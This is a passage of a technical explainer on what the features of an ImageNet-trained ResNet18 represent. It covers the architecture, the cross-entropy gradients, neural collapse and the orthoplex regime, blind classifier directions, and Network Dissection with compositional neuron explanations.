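# What a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet labels represents: interpretability studies of its image features

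## The network, its 512 features and how a concept can be present in them

ResNet18 is a convolutional neural network that sorts photographs into classes. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced it as the smallest of five related networks, the largest of which has 152 layers. Its standard training set is ImageNet-1k, which contains about 1.28 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels such as "Siberian husky" or "school bus". The trained network turns a photograph into 512 numbers, its features, and the last layer computes the predicted class from these features alone.

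Interpretability research tries to find out what the network's 512 features represent. One might increase when the picture contains a dog, another when it contains stripes, and another in response to a mixture that nobody can name. The labels determine which photographs the network has to tell apart, but not which properties it uses to do so, and the features may also represent properties that no label names, such as snow or a human face. The term "ImageNet ResNet18" refers to the particular network trained on the 1,000 labels with cross-entropy, an objective that grows as the probability given to the correct class shrinks.

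### One photograph on its way through the network

PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, distributes a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. Its documentation page, *resnet18*, describes how to prepare an image for the network. A photograph of a woman walking a Siberian husky through snow, for example, is resized to 256 pixels and cropped to the central square of 224 by 224 pixels, and its colour values are rescaled.

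The first layer is a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The result is a map of how strongly each part of the image matches the filter. ResNet18's first layer has 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels and moves them two pixels at a time, producing 64 maps, or channels, of 112 by 112 values. A function called ReLU then replaces negative values with zero, and a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which halves the height and width of each map to 56 by 56. Four stages follow, and each one after the first halves the height and width again and doubles the number of channels.

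| Part | Name in PyTorch's code | Grid | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | conv1 | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| Stage 1 | layer1 | 56 × 56 | 64 |
| Stage 2 | layer2 | 28 × 28 | 128 |
| Stage 3 | layer3 | 14 × 14 | 256 |
| Stage 4 | layer4 | 7 × 7 | 512 |
| Average pooling | avgpool | 1 × 1 | 512 |
| Linear classifier | fc | none | 1,000 outputs |

Each of the four stages has two blocks, and each block has two convolutions with 3 by 3 filters. These sixteen convolutions, plus the first convolution and the final linear layer, make up the 18 weighted layers counted in the name ResNet18.

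A skip connection runs around every block. If x is the block's input and F(x) the result of its two convolutions, the block's output is ReLU(F(x) + x). The addition goes channel by channel, so channel 17 at the end of a stage is channel 17 from the middle of that stage plus a correction. Channels don't correspond in this way across the start of stages 2, 3 and 4, where the input is the wrong size to be added directly. PyTorch's implementation (*Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*) first passes it through a 1 by 1 convolution, which mixes the channels. Kaiming He and colleagues added skip connections because very deep networks trained badly without them. At 34 layers, the connections reduced the error on ImageNet from 28.54% to 25.03%. At 18 layers, the error was almost the same without them (27.94%) as with them (27.88%).

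After stage 4 the photograph of the husky has become 512 maps of 7 by 7 responses. The network averages each map over its 49 positions, and the resulting 512 numbers form the penultimate layer, which many papers call "avgpool" after its name in the code. The linear classifier then computes a score for every class c,

z_c = b_c + w_c1·h_1 + w_c2·h_2 + … + w_c512·h_512,

where h_1 to h_512 are the features, w_c1 to w_c512 the weights for that class and b_c a constant. A final function, the softmax, converts the 1,000 scores into probabilities.

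The network has 11,689,512 parameters, of which 513,000, or about 4%, are in the classifier. PyTorch's copy ranks the correct class first for 69.758% of the validation photographs and among its top five for 89.078%. He and colleagues reported an error of 27.88%, which is a slightly higher accuracy (72.12%), but they averaged the predictions over ten crops of each photograph, whereas PyTorch uses one.

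### What ReLU and averaging do to the features

The last block ends with a ReLU, whose outputs are zero or larger. The 512 features are averages of these outputs, so none of them can be negative. A feature that rises when there is snow can only stay near zero on a photograph without it. But the classifier's weights can have either sign, and a feature with a negative weight for "Siberian husky" counts against that class whenever it is active.

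Averaging also hides how much of the image a response covers. A channel with a response of 4.9 at one of its 49 positions and zero at the other 48 has an average of 0.1, the same as a channel with a response of 0.1 at every position. The classifier therefore cannot distinguish a small, intense match from a faint one spread over the whole picture. Small objects also contribute less to the average. A leash that produces a response at two positions contributes two forty-ninths of that response to the feature, while a dog that fills a third of the frame can contribute about eight times as much at the same strength.

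The averaging also discards position, since shuffling the 49 responses of a map leaves their average unchanged. The features can still contain information about layout, because the filter sizes and step widths of the layers let one position in the last grid draw on a patch 435 pixels wide, which is wider than the photograph. A channel in stage 4 can therefore respond to an arrangement, such as a head above a body, before the averaging. Because the patch is so wide, the 7 by 7 grid locates things only roughly.

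### ImageNet-1k and its labels

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, took the data set's classes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. They searched the web for photographs of each class, which paid workers then checked. The training set has 1,281,167 photographs, between 732 and 1,300 per class, and the validation set has 50 per class. The labels are accurate, and the team found only five errors in 1,500 test photographs. But each photograph has a single label, however many things it shows, so the woman, the leash and the snow in the example are unlabelled.

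The team also chose the classes so that none is an ancestor of another in the hierarchy. As a result, there are classes for individual dog breeds but no class "dog". Many of the breeds were added in 2012, when the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to make the task harder. Russakovsky and colleagues put the number of breeds at 120. The label list in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* has 118 domestic breeds, from 151 (Chihuahua) to 268 (Mexican hairless), with the dingo, the dhole and the African hunting dog a few places later. Nearly one class in eight is therefore a dog breed, while only five classes are domestic cats. Training on these labels requires the network to separate Norfolk terriers from Norwich terriers but never to answer "dog", although a feature shared by all the breeds would help to rule out the other 880 or so classes at once.

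Most of the remaining labels name animals, tools, vehicles, clothes, food and buildings. Ten name landscape features, including "alp", "valley" and "seashore", and a few name materials, such as "velvet" and "wool". There is no general class for people, only the three specific classes "ballplayer", "groom" and "scuba diver".

People are nevertheless common in the photographs. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, marked every face in the data set and found at least one in 243,198 of 1,431,093 images, or 17%. This undercounts people, since someone photographed from behind has no visible face. Faces appear in 59% of the clothing photographs and 48% of those of musical instruments, but in under 2% of those of birds and insects, so a face is a useful clue to the class even though no label names it. This makes faces a good test of whether training on labels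 produces only the labelled concepts. When Yang and colleagues blurred all the faces and trained several kinds of network on the result, top-5 accuracy fell by only 0.4% on average. Networks can therefore classify almost as well without clear faces, but a network trained on the original photographs may still use them.

### Units, directions and superposition

A unit is one channel of a layer, or one of the 512 numbers in the penultimate layer. Many papers call a unit a "neuron". *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), for example, uses "neuron" for a channel and summarises the channel's activation map by its average. For the output channels of stage 4, this average is exactly the penultimate feature.

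A unit that responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, rather than standing for just one, is called polysemantic. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) shows an example in a ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18, trained on ImageNet photographs without labels by a method called DINO. The unit's top-activating images, the photographs to which it responds most strongly, include both mushrooms and water towers.

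A concept may also lie along a direction, a weighted combination of units, without belonging to any single unit. In an invented layer with two units, let a dog produce the response (1, 0), a coral (0, 1) and a wheel (0.7, 0.7). Both units are polysemantic, as one responds to dogs and wheels and the other to corals and wheels. Multiplying each response by 0.7 and adding the two gives 0.98 for a wheel and 0.7 for a dog or a coral alone, so a threshold between these values detects wheels, and the two units can represent three concepts. However, the concepts can interfere with each other. A photograph with both a dog and a coral would give (1, 1), which scores 1.4 and is mistaken for a wheel. The scheme therefore works well only when the concepts rarely occur together.

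Superposition is the hypothesis that trained networks store more concepts in a layer than it has units, by representing them as directions at nearly right angles to one another. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles, but for far more at nearly right angles. If the hypothesis is correct, studying units one at a time would miss much of what a layer contains. This possibility motivates tools such as sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of directions.

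### Three senses of "represented"

Researchers who write that a network represents snow can mean that some unit has clearly higher values on snowy photographs than on others. They can also mean that a linear probe, a linear classifier fitted to the frozen features, can use all 512 features together to predict whether there is snow. Or they can mean that the network's output depends on snow, so that the class probabilities change when the part of the features that encodes snow changes. If a unit responds strongly to snow, a probe will also succeed, because it can put all its weight on that unit. Otherwise, a network can represent snow in one of these senses but not another, as three invented cases show.

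A probe can detect a concept from the 512 features even if no single unit responds to it strongly and the network's output does not depend on it. Suppose a person in the picture adds 0.02 to every feature, and each feature varies independently around 1 from photograph to photograph, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If half the photographs contain a person, a threshold on a single feature sorts 52% of them correctly, barely better than chance. A threshold on the sum of the features sorts 87% correctly, because a person raises the sum by 10.2 and its standard deviation is 4.5. If the 512 weights for each class also add up to zero, adding the same amount to every feature changes no class score.

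Suppose one unit rises from 0 to 3 when an image contains snow, and the classifier gives that unit the same weight for all 1,000 classes. The unit would look like a snow detector, and a probe would detect snow easily. But snow would change every class score by the same amount, and because the softmax depends only on differences between scores, the prediction would stay the same.

A collar can affect the network's output even when a linear probe can't reliably detect it. For example, a collar might raise one unit from 1 to 2 in photographs of dogs and lower it from 2 to 1 in photographs of cats, while a second unit is 1 for dogs and 0 for cats. Over equal numbers of dogs and cats, the first unit has the same average with and without a collar, and no linear probe on the two units can correctly classify all four kinds of photograph by whether they contain a collar. The output still depends on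 the collar in every photograph, provided the first unit's weight differs between classes.

Because the classifier is linear, a feature's contribution to the score of a class is exactly the feature multiplied by its weight for that class. Kalibhat and colleagues rank features by this product to explain wrong predictions. This common shortcut can mislead, as in the snow case, because a large contribution to one class's score matters little if the rival classes receive the same.

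### One architecture, several networks

ResNet18 is far from the most accurate network of its kind, and researchers probably use it for practical reasons. The trained network is a 44.7 MB file and needs about 1.8 billion multiply-add operations per photograph, so running it over a whole data set or retraining it under changed conditions takes little compute. A person can also look through its 512 penultimate units one by one. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 such units and more than twice the parameters, and PyTorch's version ranks the correct class first for 76.1% of photographs.

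The name "ResNet18" refers only to the architecture, and papers use it for networks trained in quite different ways. Oikarinen and Weng study a ResNet18 trained on Places365, a data set with labels for 365 kinds of scene. Their ImageNet network is a ResNet-50, so their main experiments don't cover the ImageNet ResNet18. Kalibhat and colleagues use a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. Its training method, SimCLR, adjusts the network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same photograph and different features to different photographs. One of its 512 units responds to the corded white coat of the komondor. This dog breed is an ImageNet class, but the unit can't be credited to the labels because the network was trained without them.

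More than one ResNet18 has been trained on ImageNet labels. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet18.a1_in1k* describes one trained on the same 1,000 classes as PyTorch's copy, but with a different optimiser and with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Its 512 features do not necessarily match those of PyTorch's copy one to one.

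## What training on class labels asks of the last features

ImageNet's labels give the correct class of each photograph but no target values for the 512 features. Apart from weight decay, a general penalty on large weights, training changes the features only to make the correct class more probable. Only the linear classifier and the softmax lie between the features and the loss, so a short calculation gives the direction each training step pushes the features.

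### The gradient with respect to the features

Let h stand for the 512 features, w_c for the weights of class c and y for the correct class. In this notation the class score is z_c = b_c + w_c·h, and the softmax probability and the cross-entropy loss are

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

L = −log p_y = log Σ_j exp(z_j) − z_y

The loss is 0 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 1, about 0.69 if it gives 0.5, and about 6.9 if it gives 0.001.

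Differentiating log Σ_j exp(z_j) with respect to z_c gives exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_c. The term −z_y contributes −1 for the correct class and nothing for the others. The derivative of the loss is therefore p_c for a wrong class and p_y − 1 for the correct one. Each score depends on h through its own weight vector, so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂h = Σ_c p_c w_c − w_y.

The sum is an average of the weight vectors, weighted by the probabilities the network assigns to the classes. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it pushes h towards the weight vector of the correct class and away from this average. A feature grows if its weight for the correct class is higher than its average weight, and shrinks if it is lower, for example because the feature favours a likely rival class.

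Because the probabilities add up to 1, the gradient also equals Σ_c p_c (w_c − w_y). The term for the correct class is zero, and each other class is weighted by its probability. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a Siberian husky a probability of 0.3 for "malamute", a similar sled dog, and 0.001 for "school bus". If the weights for both classes differ from the husky's by the same amount, "malamute" contributes 300 times as much to the gradient as "school bus". Because ImageNet has so many dog breeds, much of the gradient for a photograph of a dog probably comes from other breeds once the network can tell dogs from vehicles.

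Training changes h only by changing the filters in the layers below. Each feature is the average of 49 responses, so each response receives one forty-ninth of the feature's gradient, and the last ReLU passes that gradient back only where its output is above zero. A feature that is zero everywhere on a photograph therefore gets no correction from that photograph. The filters are shared across photographs, so a change that helps with one alters the features of all the others.

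### An example with two features

Suppose a network has two features and three classes, with weight vectors A = (2, 0), B = (0, 2) and C = (0, 0) and no constants. A photograph of class A produces h = (1, 0.8). The scores are 2, 1.6 and 0, the probabilities about 0.55, 0.37 and 0.08, and the loss is 0.59. The average weight vector is

0.55 × (2, 0) + 0.37 × (0, 2) + 0.08 × (0, 0) ≈ (1.11, 0.74),

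and subtracting A's weights gives a gradient of about (−0.89, 0.74).

A descent step of size 0.5 subtracts half the gradient. It raises the first feature from 1 to about 1.45 and lowers the second from 0.8 to about 0.43. The probability of A rises to 0.84 and the loss falls to 0.17.

The training step shrinks the second feature even if what it detects is in the picture. Suppose A is "Siberian husky", B is "alp" and the second feature responds to snow. There is snow behind the dog, but the response makes "alp" more likely, so the training step weakens it. A network with more features could keep the response to snow and cancel its effect, for example with a dog feature that has a negative weight for "alp". The loss is the same for both solutions if they produce the same probabilities.

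Training on labels does not directly strengthen or weaken a feature that has the same weight for every class, such as the invented snow unit of the previous section. The feature's average weight equals its weight for the correct class, so its gradient is zero.

### Neural collapse

The softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1, so the loss stays above zero even when the network classifies every training photograph correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho found four changes in the features when training continues past this point, and named these changes neural collapse (*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, 2020). In the table, μ_c is the mean feature vector of the training images of class c, μ_G is the mean over all classes, and C is the number of classes.

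| Property | Change during training | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Variability collapse (NC1) | The features of each image approach the mean of its class | Covariance within classes is 0 |
| Simplex arrangement (NC2) | The centred class means μ_c − μ_G become equally long and equally far apart | Cosine of −1/(C − 1) between every pair |
| Self-duality (NC3) | The classifier's weights align with the centred class means | w_c proportional to μ_c − μ_G |
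| Nearest-mean decisions (NC4) | The classifier chooses the class whose mean is closest to h | Same choice for every h |

If collapse were complete, a husky in snow and a husky on a lawn would have identical features. The 1.28 million training photographs would produce only 1,000 different vectors, and a linear probe could predict snow only from how often each class appears in it. The degree of collapse therefore limits what an interpretability study can find in the penultimate layer besides the class.

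The gradients may explain why collapse happens. The derivative of the loss with respect to w_y is (p_y − 1)h, so a descent step moves the weights of the correct class towards the photograph's features, while the features move towards those weights. Over many photographs, the features of a class all move towards the same weight vector, which itself moves towards their average. Papyan and colleagues also proved that self-duality and nearest-mean decisions follow once variability collapse and the simplex arrangement are complete. For cross-entropy, their proof builds on an earlier theorem that gradient descent on fixed, separable features converges to the classifier with the widest margin between classes.

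### How far collapse goes on ImageNet

Papyan and colleagues trained three families of networks on seven data sets. They used ResNet18 only for the four easiest, which have ten classes each: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothes), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR10 (small photographs). On ImageNet they trained VGG19, ResNet152 and DenseNet201 for 300 epochs (passes through the data), with 600 photographs per class. They did not use data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips each photograph so that it looks slightly different every time.

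They measured variability collapse as tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, which compares the spread within classes with the spread between them. Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B the covariance of the class means, † the pseudo-inverse and C the number of classes. The measure fell during training on every data set, but not equally far. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) read values of around 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 on ImageNet from the published curves for one family of networks. For 1,000 classes, a value of 1 means that the variance within classes is about as large as the variance between them, on average over the 999 directions in which the means differ. Directions with very little variance between classes can dominate this average, so a network can have a high value and still separate its training classes almost perfectly.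 *Robust Weight Imprinting* (2025) adds that the measure depends on the number of features and classes, which makes comparisons between data sets less exact.

A simpler measure shows the same contrast. Zhu and colleagues divide the typical distance of an image's features from their class mean by the length of that mean. When they trained a ResNet18 on MNIST with their ImageNet settings, the ratio was 0.00075. For ImageNet, they quote a ratio of 0.33 from a 2024 study by Jiequan Cui and colleagues, but they don't name the network. The ImageNet ratio may understate the spread, because if a network's features cannot be negative, the class means have a large part in common, which makes them longer without helping to separate the classes.

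Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the difficulty of ImageNet and partly to training practice. Engineers usually stop training long before the features could collapse fully, and augmentation adds variation within each class. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, classes with low accuracy have more widely spread features than classes with high accuracy, and the gap widens during training. A concept that varies within a class may therefore be easier to find in some classes than in others.

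None of these studies measured collapse in the ImageNet ResNet18, but it is probably far from complete there. Papyan and colleagues define the terminal phase on ImageNet as starting at 99.6% training accuracy, which a network as small as ResNet18 is unlikely to reach on augmented photographs. Their networks also differ from those in common use. Their ResNet152 dropped from 65.41% to 64.45% test accuracy because of training past this threshold, while PyTorch's much smaller ResNet18 reaches nearly 70%.

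*MahaVar* (2026) notes that features collapse fully only after long training beyond zero error, but that researchers have observed trends toward collapse earlier in many architectures. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), however, reports no strong evidence of collapse in a ResNet-50 during a standard training run on Waterbirds (birds on land and water backgrounds) or CelebA (celebrity portraits). According to *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025), collapse can progress independently of the convergence of the training loss, so a low loss alone does not show how far collapse has gone.

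Features that collapse on the training images may not collapse on new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that a ResNet18's features collapsed on CIFAR10's training images but not on the test images. *Explaining Grokking* proves that the gap between the variance in the training data and the variance in the population shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of training images per class. The two results are compatible because such a bound can include a large constant. The difference between training and new images matters for interpretability because researchers often look for a unit's top-activating images among photographs that the network did not see in training.

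### 1,000 classes in 512 dimensions

ResNet18 could not reach the simplex arrangement on ImageNet even with unlimited training, because the arrangement needs 999 dimensions and ResNet18 has only 512 features. Three equally spaced vectors form a triangle in two dimensions, four form a tetrahedron in three, and 1,000, one for each class, need 999. The ImageNet networks of Papyan and colleagues all have more than 999 features (ResNet152 has 2,048).

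The Welch bound limits how close to perpendicular 1,000 unit vectors in 512 dimensions can all be. The cosines of the angles between them form a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with ones on the diagonal. Its eigenvalues add up to 1,000, and at most 512 of them are nonzero. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries, and it is smallest when the 512 eigenvalues are equal, which gives 1,000²/512 ≈ 1,953. The diagonal contributes 1,000, so the squares of the other 999,000 entries add up to at least 953. The average squared cosine is therefore at least 0.00095, and at least one pair of vectors has an absolute cosine of about 0.031 or more. In the simplex arrangement, every absolute cosine is about 0.001.

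However, absolute cosine doesn't quite measure how easily a classifier can tell two vectors apart. Vectors that point in opposite directions are the easiest to tell apart, but their absolute cosine is 1, the worst possible value. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) instead measures the distance from each class's weight vector to the convex hull of all the others, which is the smallest convex region that contains them. The paper defines a softmax code as an arrangement that makes the smallest of these distances as large as possible. Its analysis assumes features and weights of length 1, no constants b_c, and features that can take any position regardless of the layers below. It also divides the scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax. As the temperature approaches zero, the best classifier weights form a softmax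 code.

With 512 features, 1,000 classes fall in a range that mathematicians understand well, from 514 (two more than the number of dimensions) to 1,024 (twice the number). In this range, one solution is to place each class at the positive or negative end of one of the 512 axes. The axes have 1,024 ends, so 24 stay empty. The angle between any two vectors is then at least 90 degrees, and the distance of each vector from the hull of the others is 1. The simplex, which needs 999 dimensions, would give angles of 90.06 degrees and distances of 1.001. By this measure, having only 512 dimensions barely reduces the separation between classes.

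Experiments with real networks also show that the number of features can be fairly low. When Jiang and colleagues reduced the number of features in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, accuracy declined only slowly. They also trained a ResNet18 with only ten features on the 100 classes of CIFAR100. At low temperatures, the features of each class collapsed to their mean, and the classifier's weights aligned with these class means and approached a softmax code.

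Jiang and colleagues left open whether each class's features must collapse onto its weight vector when there are more classes than the simplex can hold. Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026), in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, proved that they must in the range that includes ResNet18, as the temperature approaches zero. They also showed that the softmax codes in this range are exactly the arrangements in which no two vectors are less than a right angle apart. Many such arrangements exist, and at temperatures above zero some have a lower cross-entropy loss than others.

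The best of these arrangements consist of separate simplices at right angles to one another. The number of simplices is the number of classes minus the number of dimensions, so 1,000 classes in 512 dimensions form 488 simplices. At sufficiently low temperatures, the theorem gives one simplex of 26 classes and 487 pairs of classes pointing in opposite directions. At sufficiently high temperatures, it gives 24 triangles and 464 opposite pairs. In either case, more than 90% of the classes would have an exact opposite.

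The ImageNet ResNet18 does not meet the assumptions of this theory. Its features cannot be negative, so two class means can point in opposite directions only after the overall mean is subtracted. Its features and weights can also differ in length, though weight decay usually limits them. Jiang and colleagues compared fixed lengths with weight decay in a ResNet18 with two features and 30 classes from CIFAR100. The class means were evenly spaced when the lengths were fixed, but had unequal lengths and uneven spacing with weight decay. The classifier's weights still pointed in the same directions as the means, so alignment seems safer to expect than even spacing in an ordinary network.

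Unlike the simplex, these arrangements place some pairs of classes closer together than others, so it matters which class goes where. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with two features on the CIFAR10 classes automobile, cat, dog and truck. The best arrangement is a cross, in which each class has two neighbours at right angles and one opposite. In all five runs, cat and dog ended up as neighbours. When they fixed the classifier so that cat and dog were opposites, test accuracy was 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the two placements that made them neighbours. With deer and horse added, placing the similar pairs far apart gave 86.37%, compared with 91.60% and 91.95% for two other placements.

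The labels in these experiments contained no information about which classes are alike, so the similarity between the classes' features must have come from the photographs and the way the network processes them. ResNet18 may also learn similar features for ImageNet's dog breeds, because their shared fur, ears and muzzles make this easier. However, the experiments used only two features and six classes, while ResNet18 has 512 features in its last layer before the classifier and 1,000 classes. The experiments also do not show whether any single unit would respond to "dog".

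### Blind directions of the classifier

The number of features also determines whether they can contain information that cannot affect the network's predictions. If h moves along a direction v, the score of class c changes in proportion to w_c·v. The probabilities stay the same if this change is equal for all classes. With 1,000 classes, this requires v to satisfy 999 equations, (w_c − w_1)·v = 0, one for each class other than the first.

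A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so the 999 equations leave at least 1,049 independent directions in which the features can change without affecting the class probabilities. These are the classifier's blind directions. A ResNet18 has only 512 features, and 999 equations in 512 unknowns usually have no solution except v = 0. A ResNet18 could still have a blind direction, for example if one unit had the same weight for every class, but its layer sizes don't guarantee one.

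The gradient is a combination of the differences w_c − w_y, so it is at right angles to every blind direction. In a ResNet-50, the loss therefore does not directly constrain how the features vary in at least 1,049 dimensions. The features of a husky in snow and a husky on a lawn could differ greatly along these directions without affecting the classification. In a ResNet18 without blind directions, any difference between the two photographs' features changes at least one class score relative to another, so information about the snow has to lie along directions that also affect the class scores. The change can be too small to matter, so ResNet18 need not lose this information, but findings about a ResNet-50 need not apply to ResNet18.

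Blind directions also make collapse harder to measure. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) points out that when there are many more features than classes, the ordinary variance within classes includes variance that does not affect the classifier's output. It instead uses a measure adjusted to the classifier's geometry. The measure of Papyan and colleagues can approach zero while the features of a class still vary widely in directions where the class means do not differ, because the pseudo-inverse ignores those directions.

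*Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) reports experiments on fully connected networks with 4,096 units per layer, trained with squared error on data sets of 10 or 100 classes. In the last hidden layer, the usual measure of variability collapse fell by two to three orders of magnitude, while a topological measure of the variability within classes rose. One possible explanation is that the features vary within classes in directions that the usual measure ignores. ResNet18 has 512 features, fewer than the number of ImageNet classes, so its class means can differ in every dimension and the usual measure should ignore much less variation.

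### What the loss leaves undetermined

The loss depends on the features only through the class scores, and many sets of features give the same scores. In the example with two features, the network could produce h_1 + 0.5h_2 and 0.5h_1 + h_2 instead of h_1 and h_2. The photograph's features would then change from (1, 0.8) to (1.4, 1.3). If the weights of class A also changed from (2, 0) to about (2.67, −1.33), and those of class B from (0, 2) to about (−1.33, 2.67), the scores would still be 2, 1.6 and 0. The loss would therefore be the same, even though each feature would now mix the evidence for both classes instead of being evidence for only one.

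Applying any invertible linear map to the 512 features, and its inverse to the classifier's weights, leaves every class probability unchanged. Cross-entropy therefore does not determine whether a concept such as "striped" has its own unit or lies along a direction that combines many units. The collapse theory does not determine this either, because a rotated simplex is still a simplex and a rotated softmax code is still a softmax code.

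Other parts of the network and its training restrict this freedom. The last ReLU rules out mixtures that would give negative features, which excludes most rotations but still allows reordering the units or mixing them with positive weights. Weight decay favours smaller weights, and the mixed features in the example need larger classifier weights. The layers below must also be able to compute the new features. These restrictions may make some concepts more likely to line up with single units, but they don't guarantee it, so how closely a trained network's units match classes or other concepts has to be measured.

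The loss also does not determine how much variation within a class survives. In the original example, two photographs of class A could have features (4, 0.5) and (5, 1). The probability of A is 0.9988 for one and 0.9996 for the other, so both losses are close to zero and further training hardly changes the features of either. Yet these features are further apart than the points before and after the descent step in the earlier example. This difference could encode snow, a pose or the presence of a person, and a linear probe on the trained features can test whether it does.

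## Matching single units to labelled concepts

Researchers can test whether a unit in a trained network matches a concept, such as dog, wheel or sky, by checking whether it responds inside the areas of images that people have outlined as examples of that concept. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) uses this method to score every unit against every concept on a long list.

### Network Dissection

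The concepts come from Broden, a collection of annotated images that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing data sets. It has labels for 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

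The procedure runs the network on the images and records the unit's activation map for each. It then finds the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's responses exceed, counting every position in every image. For a channel in ResNet18's last stage, with its 7 by 7 map, this leaves about one position for every four images. Next, the procedure enlarges each map to the size of the image, filling in the values between grid points smoothly (bilinear interpolation), and marks the pixels above the threshold as active. Finally, it compares the active pixels with the pixels of each concept by their intersection over union, or IoU:

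IoU = (pixels that are both active and labelled) / (pixels that are active, labelled or both)

The counts cover every image in the collection that has a label in the concept's category. An IoU of 1 means the unit is active on exactly the labelled pixels. The unit receives the label of the concept with the highest IoU, and it counts as a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

Suppose the collection has 1,000 images of 100 by 100 pixels, or 10 million pixels. About 50,000 pixels are active, dogs cover 200,000 pixels, and 40,000 of the active pixels lie on dogs. The IoU is 40,000 / (50,000 + 200,000 − 40,000) ≈ 0.19, although 80% of the active pixels lie on dogs. Even if all of them did, the IoU would be only 0.25, because the threshold leaves too few active pixels to cover the dogs.

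The cut-off of 0.04 is much easier to reach. It requires about 9,600 of the 50,000 active pixels to lie on dogs, or 19%, compared with the 2% expected by chance. A unit can therefore count as a dog detector even when about four fifths of its strongest responses lie outside dogs. Bau and colleagues mainly wanted to compare architectures and training tasks, and they report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not how the networks rank.

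Small objects have the opposite problem. If collars cover 2,000 pixels in the example, a unit active on every collar has an IoU of at most 2,000 / 50,000 = 0.04, so it does not pass. The coarse grid makes this worse. In a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, each position of the 7 by 7 map corresponds to a 32 by 32 pixel patch. A leash five pixels wide that crosses the patch covers 160 of its 1,024 pixels, so a unit that responds only to leashes would have an IoU of about 0.16 on that patch.

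Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels for units in AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers, trained on the scene data set Places205. Among the units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the labels from Network Dissection and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the Network Dissection labels and 82% of the human-written ones, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns found there.

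Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of the same AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The next layer could undo the rotation, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Concepts in this AlexNet therefore line up with single units far more often than with random directions. The experiment did not include a ResNet18.

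### Joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

A unit that responds to several things may have a low IoU with each of them. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, therefore searched for logical formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", that match the unit's active pixels better than a single concept does. Trying every formula would take too long, so they used a beam search. The search starts with the best single concepts, joins each to every other concept on the list, keeps the ten best results and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length.

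*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* matched logical combinations of concepts to the 512 units in the last stage of a ResNet18 trained on the scene labels of Places365, using 1,105 concepts from the ADE20k part of Broden. The mean IoU was 0.059 with one concept per unit, as in Network Dissection, and 0.099 with up to ten. Unit 106, for example, had the label "bullring" and an IoU of 0.05. A formula of length ten, which included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, raised this to 0.17, so the unit appears to respond to sports fields in general.

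Part of such an improvement is automatic, because a search that allows longer formulas still includes all the shorter ones, so its best score can't be lower. Mu and Andreas therefore inspected 128 units by hand. They judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic. One unit had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. A strange formula can therefore mean that a unit responds to unrelated concepts, or that it responds to one simple thing that Broden has no label for.

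Beam search can also miss the best formula, because it discards partial formulas that score poorly. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU among those that use each concept no more than once and are built by adding one concept at a time. For a ResNet18 trained on Places365, beam search had missed the optimal formula for 9% of units. Using the optimal formulas raised the mean IoU of these units only from 0.073 to 0.077, so poor search explains very little of the low overlap.

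Some of the differences change a formula's meaning but not its score. In one case, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. None of the images show a ball pit in a dining room, so there is no evidence for this. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU without implying this.

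### Explaining weaker responses as well

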